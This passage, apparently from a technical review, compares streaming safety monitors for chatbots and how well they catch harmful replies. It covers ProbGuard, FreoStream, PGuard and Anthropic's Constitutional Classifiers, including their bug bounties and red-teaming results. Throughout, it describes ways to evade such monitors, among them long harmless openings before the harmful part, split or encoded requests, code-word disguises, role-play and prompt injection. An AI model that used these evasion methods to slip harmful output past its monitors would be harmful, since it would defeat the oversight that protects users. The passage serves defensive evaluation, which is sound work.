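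An adversary could exploit the assumption by eliciting very short replies in which the harm comes early. In an unsafe reply of exactly ten tokens, the first ten tokens are also the last ten, so the loss labels each of them both safe and unsafe. The score that minimizes the loss on such a reply alone is 0.5, and similar safe replies would pull it lower. On the film site, "It was the gardener" is short enough to benefit from this. The group found that harm this early was rare, but they counted it in ordinary data, and an adversary can make it as common as they like.

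The loss is also weak against late harm, because a monitor that reacted only in the last ten tokens of every harmful reply would satisfy it perfectly. By then the user might have read several hundred harmful tokens. In practice, Kelp's scores rise earlier in examples like the one above. But an adversary would look for replies in which the harmful part resembles safe text for as long as possible, and the penalty on changes encourages low scores until the evidence is strong. F1 improved as Li, Wu and colleagues lengthened the labelled stretches from one token to six, then fell when the stretches became too long, perhaps because the monitor learned to ignore informative jumps.

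### ProbGuard: sixteen futures after ten tokens

ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar of these monitors to StreamGuard. Both are language models trained to estimate the chance that a reply will end up unsafe, and both use 16 rollouts per prefix. The main difference is in the input. At each step, ProbGuard receives the monitored model's 50 most probable next tokens as well as the request.

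Different models split text into different tokens, so ProbGuard first turns each candidate back into text. It then looks up that text in its own vocabulary and represents it as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The input for the step is the average of the 50 embeddings, weighted by probability:

input = p₁ · e₁ + p₂ · e₂ + … + p₅₀ · e₅₀

Here *e* is a candidate's embedding and *p* is its probability, rescaled so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, the result would be close to the embedding of "the" for chatbot A and of "someone" for chatbot B.

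The target, much as for StreamGuard, is the share of rollouts that a judge labels unsafe, with each rollout limited to 512 tokens. The researchers compared targets based on fewer rollouts with a target based on 128. The resulting safe-or-unsafe decision differed in 5.6% of cases with eight rollouts, 3.6% with 16 and 2.8% with 32. These figures measure noise in the training targets, not the error rate of the finished monitor. The noise is low enough to make using 16 rollouts a reasonable way to save compute.

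For the main test, the researchers ran six existing jailbreak methods against Qwen3-8B and let each monitor decide after ten tokens whether to stop generation. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Monitor | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83% | 37.83% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.67% | 2.17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.67% | 1.17% |
| ProbGuard (8B) | 0.83% | 0.67% |

With 100 requests per method, ProbGuard let through five of 600 attempts on AdvBench and four of 600 on HarmBench. Another monitor, XGuard, matched it on HarmBench but did worse on AdvBench. If the text is still harmless after ten tokens, stopping the reply there is a forecast, so the result shows that the request and the first few words often give enough warning.

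Every request in this test was harmful, so a monitor that stopped every reply would have had a perfect score. Huang and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on a validation set but report no false positive rate on harmless requests, and they trained ProbGuard only on harmful ones. They do show that ProbGuard can distinguish degrees of risk. On one dataset of requests to Qwen3-8B, the mean squared difference between its forecast and the rollout target was 0.0141, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Using only 16 rollouts would be expected to produce roughly a third of that squared error.

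The researchers also trained a version of ProbGuard that read the chosen tokens without the probabilities of the alternatives, which helps show whether internal signals improve its predictions. This table compares the two versions' root mean squared error.

| Model writing the replies | Tokens only | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
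| Gemma 2 9B | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |

The probabilities helped on all three models, but by less than two points each. On a second measure, which compares average forecasts with average outcomes in groups of similar forecasts, the version without probabilities did better for Qwen and Gemma. Most of ProbGuard's accuracy therefore seems to come from training on rollouts, which StreamGuard also does, and little from the probabilities.

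Using more of the reply didn't help much either. Going from five tokens to 20 reduced the mean squared difference only from 0.0174 to 0.0157. ProbGuard's predictions apparently depend mostly on the request and the first five tokens. This is efficient when the request reveals the harm, but there is little reason to expect ProbGuard to help much when both the request and the opening look harmless.

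Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on prefixes of five to 15 tokens and tested its forecasts on prefixes of at most 20. Their results can't show that it resists harm that arrives hundreds of tokens later. A service could keep running the monitor as the reply grew, but ProbGuard wasn't trained on inputs that long, and its accuracy on them is unknown. The service couldn't safely rely on the early forecast either, because the rollouts stop after 512 tokens and the targets count any later harm as safe.

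### Long replies and attacks on the monitor

AERIC and Kelp have not been properly tested on late harm either. AERIC reports only stops within the first 64 tokens. Kelp's test replies run to 2,048 tokens, long enough for harm to appear late, but each has only one label, so Kelp's F1 scores don't show whether an alarm came before the harm or long after it.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitor from the same Alibaba group. Its labels are better because they apply to segments of a reply, so they show roughly where harm appears. On Qwen3-8B, adding a memory raised average F1 on replies from 0.815 to 0.845 with a gate like Kelp's, and to 0.858 with several running averages that fade at different speeds. Tracking risk over time therefore seems worthwhile, although these results don't show that it helps with late harm in particular.

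Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. These flags may not be early warnings, because the test replies come from collections such as BeaverTails and FineHarm, where harm often starts near the beginning. The figure also leaves out the unsafe replies that PGuard missed, which may well include some where the harm appeared latest and was best hidden.

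None of the published tests of AERIC, Kelp or ProbGuard includes an attack designed against the monitor itself. AERIC was tested on plain harmful requests, Kelp on adversarial requests from existing collections, and ProbGuard on six methods that other researchers had developed to defeat models. Attacks on the model only have to make it comply. Several of the methods used on ProbGuard push the model to open with agreement, which is the kind of sign a monitor can detect within ten tokens. An adversary who also had to get past the monitor would try to avoid that sign.

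Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and the defence could search for requests that keep the activations looking harmless, and they call this an open problem. *PGuard* similarly warns about attacks that leave only weak traces in the activations, and gives role-play and fiction as likely examples. It also says that its tests on fixed sets of jailbreaks do not establish robustness against attackers who adapt over several turns.

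An ordinary chatbot user is in a weaker position than the adversary Liu and colleagues describe. They can see whether the reply stops but not the activations or the monitor's score, so they have to work by trial and error. This is an advantage of internal signals for a company that keeps its model private. The advantage is smaller if the company uses a public model and a public monitor, as Alibaba's planned release of PGuard would allow, because an adversary could then practise on their own copy before trying the real service.

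## Using a forecast to cancel false alarms: FreoStream

FreoStream, from South China University of Technology and Beihang University, uses a forecast to let a reply continue when a false alarm would have cut it off, whereas StreamGuard and ProbGuard use forecasts to stop harmful replies sooner. In tests on replies from two chatbots, this cancelled between half and three-quarters of the mistaken stops and let through very few extra attacks. But the forecast can't catch harm that the first monitor misses, so it can help against late harm only indirectly.

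### An alarm and a second opinion

FreoStream's first monitor is the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6 billion parameters) with some additional training. When it flags a token as unsafe, a second model, the verifier, reviews the alarm. The verifier is the same small model with an adapter, a set of extra weights trained for this job. It reads the request and the reply so far, summarises what the reply will probably say next, reasons about whether the whole is safe and gives a verdict. Generation stops only if the verdict is also "unsafe".

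Suppose the film site's chatbot writes "The murderer is on screen from the first minute, and". The first monitor raises a false alarm at "murderer". The verifier might predict that the review will go on to praise the director's misdirection without naming anyone, and let the reply continue. If the chatbot has already written "the murderer turns out to be the gardener", the review contains a spoiler however it ends, so the verifier should confirm the alarm.

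The chatbot keeps writing while the verifier reviews an alarm, and the review can take up to 1,024 tokens. If it takes 150 tokens and both models write at the same speed, the user could receive another 150 tokens of a reply that the first monitor alone would have stopped at once. *FreoStream* reports that the total time for generation and monitoring was close to that with the original monitor, but it does not report how much text reaches the user between an alarm and a stop.

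The verifier checks a reply only after the first monitor raises an alarm, so the pair can stop only replies that the first monitor would have stopped alone. Adding the verifier can lower the false positive rate, but it can't raise recall and may reduce it.

Medical screening often works the same way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives the example of HIV, where a highly sensitive first test picks out everyone who may be infected and a highly specific second test confirms the true cases. In the terms used for monitors, its formulas are:

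recall of the pair = recall of the first · recall of the second

false positive rate of the pair = false positive rate of the first · false positive rate of the second

Suppose the first monitor catches 90% of unsafe replies and flags 20% of safe ones. If the verifier confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 25% of the false ones, the pair catches 85.5% of unsafe replies and stops 5% of safe ones. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that multiplying the two tests' separate rates assumes their errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful here because FreoStream's two models share most of their weights and may misjudge the same replies. The verifier's rates therefore have to be measured on replies that the first monitor has flagged.

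*PGuard* added a reasoning model to review its alarms and had the same limit. On replies to jailbreak attempts, precision rose from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86.36%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 unsafe replies and one cancelled false alarm. The result on ordinary requests is stronger evidence that a second check helps, since the review reduced the share of blocked replies from 0.215% to 0.056%.

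### Strengthening the first monitor

The verifier can't add detections, so FreoStream has to improve the first monitor to catch more harm. It does this in a separate training step that combines examples that have a safety label for each token with examples of the written forecasts, reasoning and verdicts that the verifier learns from.

Each batch of examples produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how training adjusts the model's weights. The reasoning examples could help the first monitor recognise disguised harm, but they also train skills it doesn't need, such as summarising a likely continuation. FreoStream therefore keeps only the part of the reasoning gradient that lies along the gradient from the token labels.

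In a model with two weights, suppose the token labels give the gradient (2, 0) and the reasoning examples give (1, 3). The part of the second that lies along the first is (1, 0). The first monitor's update uses the sum, (3, 0), and the remaining (0, 3) goes towards training the verifier's adapter. In general, if *s* is the gradient from the token labels and *r* the one from the reasoning examples, the default calculation is essentially:

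c = (r · s) / (s · s)

combined gradient = s + c · s = (1 + c) · s

The combined gradient is always a multiple of *s*, so the reasoning examples can make a training step larger or smaller, or reverse it if *c* is below −1, but they can't add a new direction. Much of the improvement may therefore come from further training on the token labels. But the researchers found that giving the reasoning part more or less weight than the default made the results worse, which suggests that it contributes something.

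The token labels come from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The researchers ran this model on a large collection of replies and kept 6,240 that it flagged. Nearly half came from sources the researchers treated as safe, so those alarms were false. The verifier learns to overrule such alarms, but the token labels apparently still mark the flagged text as unsafe. This would train the first monitor to repeat some of the larger model's mistakes and leave the verifier to correct them.

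### Results on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

The researchers tested FreoStream on replies from two chatbots, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They disguised harmful requests in four ways, discarded plain refusals, and had GPT-5 judge whether the remaining attempts succeeded despite the monitor. The attack success rate in this experiment is therefore close to the share of harmful replies that the monitor missed.

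They also measured the over-refusal rate, which is the share of replies to harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that GPT-5 classed as refusals after monitoring. The table shows the effect of each part of the design.

| Version | GPT-4o, attack success | GPT-4o, over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1, attack success | DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 17.18% | 28.37% | 8.60% | 19.38% |
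| Verifier only | 17.10% | 7.11% | 8.73% | 9.30% |
| Extra training only | 12.03% | 28.71% | 6.46% | 20.87% |
| Both (FreoStream) | 12.51% | 7.20% | 6.35% | 9.37% |

The retrained monitor and the verifier have largely separate effects. With GPT-4o, adding the verifier to the retrained monitor reduced over-refusal from 28.71% to 7.20%, while attack success rose from 12.03% to 12.51%. That rise amounts to three replies, all from one type of attack with 157 samples.

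Even those three replies may be noise. With DeepSeek-R1, adding the verifier appeared to reduce attack success from 6.46% to 6.35%. Under the stopping rule, this can't happen if the replies, the first monitor and GPT-5's judgements all stay the same, so something must have varied between the tests. The experiment can't reliably measure differences of two or three replies, but it shows that the verifier cancelled few correct alarms on these attacks.

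The extra training accounts for nearly all of the improvement in catching attacks. With the verifier in place, the extra training reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 17.10% to 12.51%, or by about 42 of 1,348 attempts. Two of the four types of disguise also appeared in the training data, but half of the improvement came from the other two. The training therefore seems to help the monitor catch disguises it wasn't trained on, although some of the harmful requests in the training and test attacks came from the same sources.

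The verifier cancelled about three-quarters of the mistaken stops for GPT-4o, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-R1. It may be better at predicting how GPT-4o's replies continue, because GPT-4o wrote both the training replies to sensitive but harmless requests and the forecasts that the verifier learned to imitate. StreamGuard's results similarly depended on which models wrote its rollouts. The comparison between the two chatbots is only suggestive, though, because their test sets contained different replies.

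The over-refusal figures are far higher than a service should expect in ordinary use. The largest drop, from 50.42% to 11.56% on GPT-4o, came on a test set of requests that several leading models had refused. *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced that set, warns that it exaggerates over-refusal. FreoStream's verifier was also trained on similar requests, since its training data included nearly 2,500 examples from the larger OR-Bench collection. But over-refusal also fell on the other three test sets, from an average of 21.5% to 5.7%.

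FreoStream also did better on both measures than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had an attack success rate of 23.95% and an over-refusal rate of 11.41% on GPT-4o. A service could reduce false alarms with less computation by raising the first monitor's threshold, but the researchers don't show how many more attacks would then get through.

FreoStream's experiments also don't show that the forecast is necessary, because their comparison removes the forecast, the reasoning and the second verdict at once. A verifier that reasoned only about the existing text might have cancelled just as many false alarms.

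### A more sensitive first monitor for late harm

With a verifier to cancel false alarms, a service could use a more sensitive first monitor, which might detect harm that a long safe opening would otherwise hide. Other developers already combine monitors in this way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system in which the first classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. That rate is acceptable because a flag leads to a review rather than a refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers select content for a reasoning model to review.

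This example uses invented figures for replies that turn harmful after a long safe opening. The strict monitor flags 4% of safe replies and the sensitive one flags 16%, but the verifier cancels three-quarters of the false alarms.

| Setup | Late harm flagged | Late harm stopped | Safe replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monitor alone | 60% | 60% | 4% |
| Sensitive monitor, verifier confirms 95% of correct alarms | 85% | 81% | 4% |
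| Sensitive monitor, verifier confirms 60% of correct alarms | 85% | 51% | 4% |

If the verifier works well, the service stops a third more of the late harm without interrupting more safe replies. If the safe opening misleads the verifier, the service does worse than with the strict monitor alone. To break even, the verifier has to confirm at least 71% (60/85) of the correct alarms.

FreoStream's forecasts may make it easier to mislead in this way. The model that wrote the training forecasts was instructed to give the most likely content and to favour probable outcomes over rare ones. If three in ten continuations of a prefix would be harmful, the most likely summary may be completely harmless, while StreamGuard's target for the same prefix would still be 0.3.

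The researchers also discarded training examples in which the forecast didn't match what the reply went on to say. This makes sense as quality control, but it probably removed many replies that took an unexpected turn. The verifier would then have been trained on few replies of the kind an adversary would try to produce.

One published example shows how hard the verifier's task can be. A user asked for a step-by-step guide to constructing a hypothetical fraud scenario for educational purposes, and the first monitor flagged the reply. The verifier cancelled the alarm because the request presented the scenario as material for analysis. The researchers count this as a corrected mistake. They may well be right, but someone planning a fraud could also describe the request as educational.

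If the first monitor keeps raising alarms after the onset, the verifier may get several chances to stop the same reply. Later reviews cover more of the harmful text and depend less on the forecast, but the user receives more of that text each time the verifier mistakenly clears the reply. The delay could also grow if alarms arrive faster than the verifier can review them, since the researchers ran only two copies of it at a time.

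*FreoStream* tests whether the verifier reduces false alarms, but not whether a service could use that reduction to catch more late harm. The researchers did not vary the first monitor's threshold. They also describe a type of attack that gets the model to write a harmless opening before the harmful part, but they report results only for four other types. The paired safe and harmful replies in SingStreamBench, from the *SingProbe Technical Report*, would suit such a test because a useful verifier would cancel alarms on the safe versions and confirm them on the harmful ones.

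## Red-teaming a monitor trained on unfinished replies: Constitutional Classifiers

FreoStream and the other monitors described so far faced attacks prepared in advance. In January 2025, Anthropic published a harder test, in which people spent two months trying to get past a monitor that predicts harm, and they could change their approach whenever it stopped them. The monitor was part of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic has since redesigned. Very few people got far against it, but a second classifier was also checking their requests and may account for much of this result.

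### Written rules and two classifiers

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an untrained person would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous than one that works nearly every time.

The system starts from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A film site's list might forbid naming the murderer and permit describing the setting. When the researchers left out the training data based on permitted content, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at a comparable rate of false alarms.

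A language model without safety training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals and multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so a disguised example can keep the label of the plain one. Unlike StreamGuard's training, this method doesn't depend on a judge recognising the disguised harm, but it covers only disguises the developers thought to include.

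The output classifier checks only the reply, so it can't decode a reply written in a code that the user set up with the model earlier. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier, which checks the request, to block attempts to set up such a code.

### One label, compared with every token's score

Like StreamGuard, the output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that gives each token a score *v*. Let *y* be the label of the finished reply, 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and let *p* be the classifier's forecast at token *t*. The loss is:

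loss = λ · L_text + Σₜ [ −y · log pₜ − (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ) ]

The researchers kept L_text, the usual loss for predicting the next token, to regularise the training, and λ sets its weight. The sum compares the forecast with the final label at every token. If *p* is simply the token's own score, this is the final-label training for the same forecast as StreamGuard's rollouts, except that the classifier has to make that forecast without access to the request.

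Sharma and colleagues then changed what counts as the forecast:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · vₜ + ω · max(v₁, …, vₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. From then on, the forecast at each token is the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, since the service can't undo a stop. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a learning signal.

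The effect on a late onset depends on how late it is. Suppose two film replies of 100 tokens share an opening of *k* tokens, after which one names the murderer and the other doesn't. Let *a* be the highest score in the opening. In the safe reply, *a* counts against the classifier at all 100 tokens, because the maximum can never fall. In the unsafe reply, a low *a* counts against it only during the opening, since the score can jump to 1 at the spoiler. If the two replies are equally common, the loss to minimise is:

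−k · log a − 100 · log(1 − a)

This is lowest when *a* is k / (k + 100).

| Length of shared opening | Best opening score, each token's own score | Best opening score, highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 50 tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 80 tokens | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The maximum therefore discourages early alarms, most strongly when the opening is short. When the opening is long, the classifier still behaves much like an ordinary forecaster. Cunningham and colleagues later cited the 0.5 in the middle column as a reason to change the training, because the opening itself is harmless. In their tests on probes, a loss that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens worked better than the maximum.

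The maximum also makes harmless text after the harm less of a problem. Without it, the classifier would be trained to give every polite closing sentence of a harmful reply a high score. But the maximum doesn't add up weak evidence. If five fragments each score 0.3, the maximum stays at 0.3 unless the classifier connects them as it reads and raises its score.

The researchers gave the output classifier a scoring layer because this made streaming simpler, although classifiers that labeled text by predicting a word were more accurate. The accuracy gap was smaller for replies than for requests.

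### Two months against the prototype

The first test used a prototype in which both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic ran it with the security company HackerOne as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" comes from this interval. The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' own reports of their hours.

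A universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and the largest reward was $15,000. To grade the answers, the researchers listed the details that a model without safeguards usually gives for each question. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once.

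None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six questions by combining several reports.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports support him if a few answers are enough to do harm. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect with a simple model of a long project in which every step has to succeed. They give each step a 95% chance of success with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant, they assume the first kind of answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the chance per step is:

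0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is then about 36,000 times lower than with an unguarded model (the paper's own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000 times). Over five steps, it is only about three times lower. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice a person can notice a failure and ask again. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

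The grading was a weak point. The most successful reports mostly relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases of the questions or on very long answers, which could both earn points without giving usable instructions. Some participants therefore obtained less than their passing grades suggest. But participants could also claim a reward for answers with half the usual detail, so they had limited reason to look for anything stronger.

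The prototype's biggest drawback was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A monitor that blocks this much can stop attacks far more easily than one people would tolerate. The two months of red-teaming therefore show that outsiders struggled to beat a very strict system, but not how well a usable one would have held up.

### Automated tests of a cheaper version

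Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku on rules about chemical weapons alone, with more examples of permitted content. It tested them on synthetic attacks that combined known techniques with new ones, some designed to get past classifiers. Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4.4% with both running. The standard for success was lower than in the bug bounty. An answer had to cover at least two topics, and about a quarter of those in a typical unguarded answer, before a language model made a final check.

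Part of the test used kinds of disguise that were absent from the training data. The output classifiers did better on these attacks than on familiar ones, but Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations other than good generalisation. The researchers had disguised the requests in new ways, but the replies were not necessarily of a new kind. The unfamiliar attacks also tended to make the model's answers worse, and the poor answers may have looked more suspicious.

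The new version was much less intrusive. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The burden fell mainly on people with questions about chemistry:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that Claude refused |
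| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The two classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the sample behind the estimate, requests averaged about 19,300 tokens, including any earlier conversation, and replies averaged about 600. Both classifiers were the same size, so the output classifier, which monitors the reply, accounted for only about 3% of the added cost, or less than one percentage point.

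These tests mostly judged whole replies, so an attack counted as blocked even if the output classifier flagged it only at the last sentence. Sharma and colleagues checked for such late blocks in 10,000 attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each reply the output classifier had stopped, cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, and used a language model to judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

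That is reassuring about the system, but the denominator includes every attempt that the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. The researchers don't report how many replies the output classifier stopped. If it stopped 1,000, nearly 12% of the stops came too late, and if it stopped 5,000, about 2% did. They also didn't mark where harm began, so an early stop could mean that the classifier predicted the harm or reacted quickly to its first sign.

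### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's page on the challenge, 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort in total. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

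According to a footnote on the page, the 339 are only the people who passed at least one question. A total of 13,960 users tried the challenge, logging more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The success rate is therefore 1.2% among those who passed a question, or 0.03% among all users. The higher figure is more useful for judging a determined adversary, since many of the users who passed no questions may have sent a few messages and left.

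Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed on the sixth and seventh days. The team found the universal jailbreak. Anthropic classed another jailbreak as borderline because it required feeding the model parts of one answer and substantially changing the approach for some questions. The other two didn't meet Anthropic's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

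The winners needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. In Anthropic's comparison, their passing answers earned on average about 69% of the points earned by a model without safeguards, although they earned slightly more on one question. The shortfall is partly due to the rules. Participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, and might have obtained more detail if they had needed it.

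The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found.

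Anthropic tested this kind of retraining on about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's red-teaming. A language model wrote variations on attacks from the first half of the period, and the researchers trained a new classifier on them. The attack success rate on prompts from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took under an hour, so a service could respond quickly to a known jailbreak. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret would delay that response, and Anthropic expects some future attacks to need a different kind of defence.

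Classifiers of this type went into regular use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first only against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that a further bug bounty and other red-teaming had already revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", for which the company had found remedies.

### The output classifier's share

Only one published test begins to separate the effects of the two classifiers. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype's red-teaming against several versions of the system.

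| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even for the unprotected model, probably because participants reworded many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The researchers didn't test it alone, but judging from the table, it would have reduced attack success from 14% to somewhere between 0.5% and 12.5% by itself. The rate would have been 0.5% if it had also caught everything the input classifier caught, and 12.5% if it had caught none of those attacks.

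Even a good result for the output classifier alone would not show whether forecasting helped, because the classifier may have stopped most attacks only after harm had appeared, as a boundary detector would. As in the StreamGuard tests, no boundary detector was trained on the same replies for comparison, and none of the three exercises sorted attacks by how late the harm appeared.

The successful approaches in the public challenge suggest where the system was weak. Anthropic lists encodings meant to get past the output classifier, role-play, replacing telltale words with harmless ones, and prompt injection (inserting instructions that override the original ones). The list does not include a long innocuous opening. Participants may have tried one and failed, or they may never have needed it because disguise worked well enough. After later tests found more attacks that relied on disguise, Anthropic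 replaced the two classifiers in January 2026 with a design that reads the request and reply together.

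## Reading request and reply together: Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic reported two kinds of attack that could get past its 2025 classifiers. One hid the request from the classifier that read requests, and the other hid the answer from the classifier that read replies. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its request, and then made it efficient enough to run on all of a chatbot's traffic. Paid attackers found fewer ways past the new systems, although the counts are small. The improvement probably comes more from reading the request and reply together than from better forecasting. The training of the first stage, which uses little compute, discourages early alarms.

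### What a one-sided monitor misses

In the first kind of attack, the user splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through a longer harmless text and has the model put them back together. All the information is in the request, so a classifier that reads requests could in principle work out what the user wants. But it would have to reassemble the pieces itself, and it is usually a smaller model than the chatbot, with no chance to write out its reasoning. A classifier that reads replies might still catch the answer, unless the user also asks the model to disguise it.

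The second kind of attack is disguise. A reply in a common encoding can be decoded on its own, but other disguises make sense only alongside the request. Suppose a user of the film site gets the chatbot to refer to each character by a colour and to describe the last scene as a painting. The reply ends, "The last corner of the canvas is green." This reveals that the gardener is the murderer, but only to someone who knows that green stands for the gardener.

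Better forecasting does not help a monitor that reads only this reply, because once the reply is finished there is no more text to predict. Suppose 1,000 replies end with the same sentence, of which 995 are about real paintings and five use the colour code. The most accurate score based on the reply alone is 0.005 for all 1,000. A monitor that also reads the requests can score the five near 1 and the rest near 0.

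A monitor that reads only the request has to decide before the chatbot has written anything. If one colour game in ten leads to a spoiler, the monitor can at best give each game a 0.1 probability of doing so, and it must either allow them all or stop nine harmless games for each harmful one. Anthropic had trained its 2025 input classifier to block attempts to set up codes, which reduces the danger but can also block people who want a code for an innocent purpose.

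These attacks usually make answers worse, because the model has to decode the request and disguise the reply as well as solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss by giving Claude Opus 4 the GPQA Diamond science questions under two attacks that split the request and disguised the output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about half.

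The researchers caution against relying on this loss. The difference between the two attacks suggests that adversaries could develop others that reduce accuracy less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the request, which is the hardest kind to detect, so the test does not show how much such a disguise would reduce accuracy. A given percentage loss also protects less as models improve, since a much stronger model at half its ability may still be more useful to an attacker than an older one at full ability.

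### How the exchange classifier works

The exchange classifier makes its first judgement before the reply begins and keeps revising it:

1. It reads the request and scores it. If the score is too high, the service refuses.
2. As the chatbot writes, the classifier receives the new tokens in batches and scores the reply so far, with the request and the rest of the conversation in view.
3. If a score crosses the threshold, the service stops the reply.

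In the colour game, the first step might give the request a low score because it looks like an unusual but harmless exercise. When "green" appears in the reply, the classifier can connect it with the gardener and stop the reply. It doesn't need a forecast to do this, although a good one could let it stop the reply a few words earlier.

Rereading a long request with every batch would take a lot of computation. The service avoids most of this by storing and reusing the classifier's calculations for the request.

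Cunningham and colleagues gave their standard input classifier the reply as well as the request, and it needed no special training for the new task. They had noticed that attacks that scatter a request in fragments often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the model reassembles the fragments in ways that resemble the ciphers the classifier had learned to block.

Reading both the request and the reply removes only some of the ambiguity. The classifier still has to work out the disguise, and a code that a large chatbot can follow may be too hard for a smaller classifier. The attacker can also put text in the request that makes the reply seem innocent, which would have no effect on a classifier that reads only the reply. For this reason, a service could run an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention that option but tested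 the exchange classifier alone, which is simpler.

### The comparison with two separate classifiers

Anthropic tested the designs through a bug bounty. Participants had to find one strategy that would get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in the 2025 programme, an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. An attack that produced passing answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

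The comparison used a new implementation of the older design, not the far stricter 2025 prototype. Anthropic set the classifiers in both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which leaves out people who used the free access for something else.

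| | Two separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | 1.87 | 0.89 |
| Attacks that passed on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks, by participants' own estimates | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

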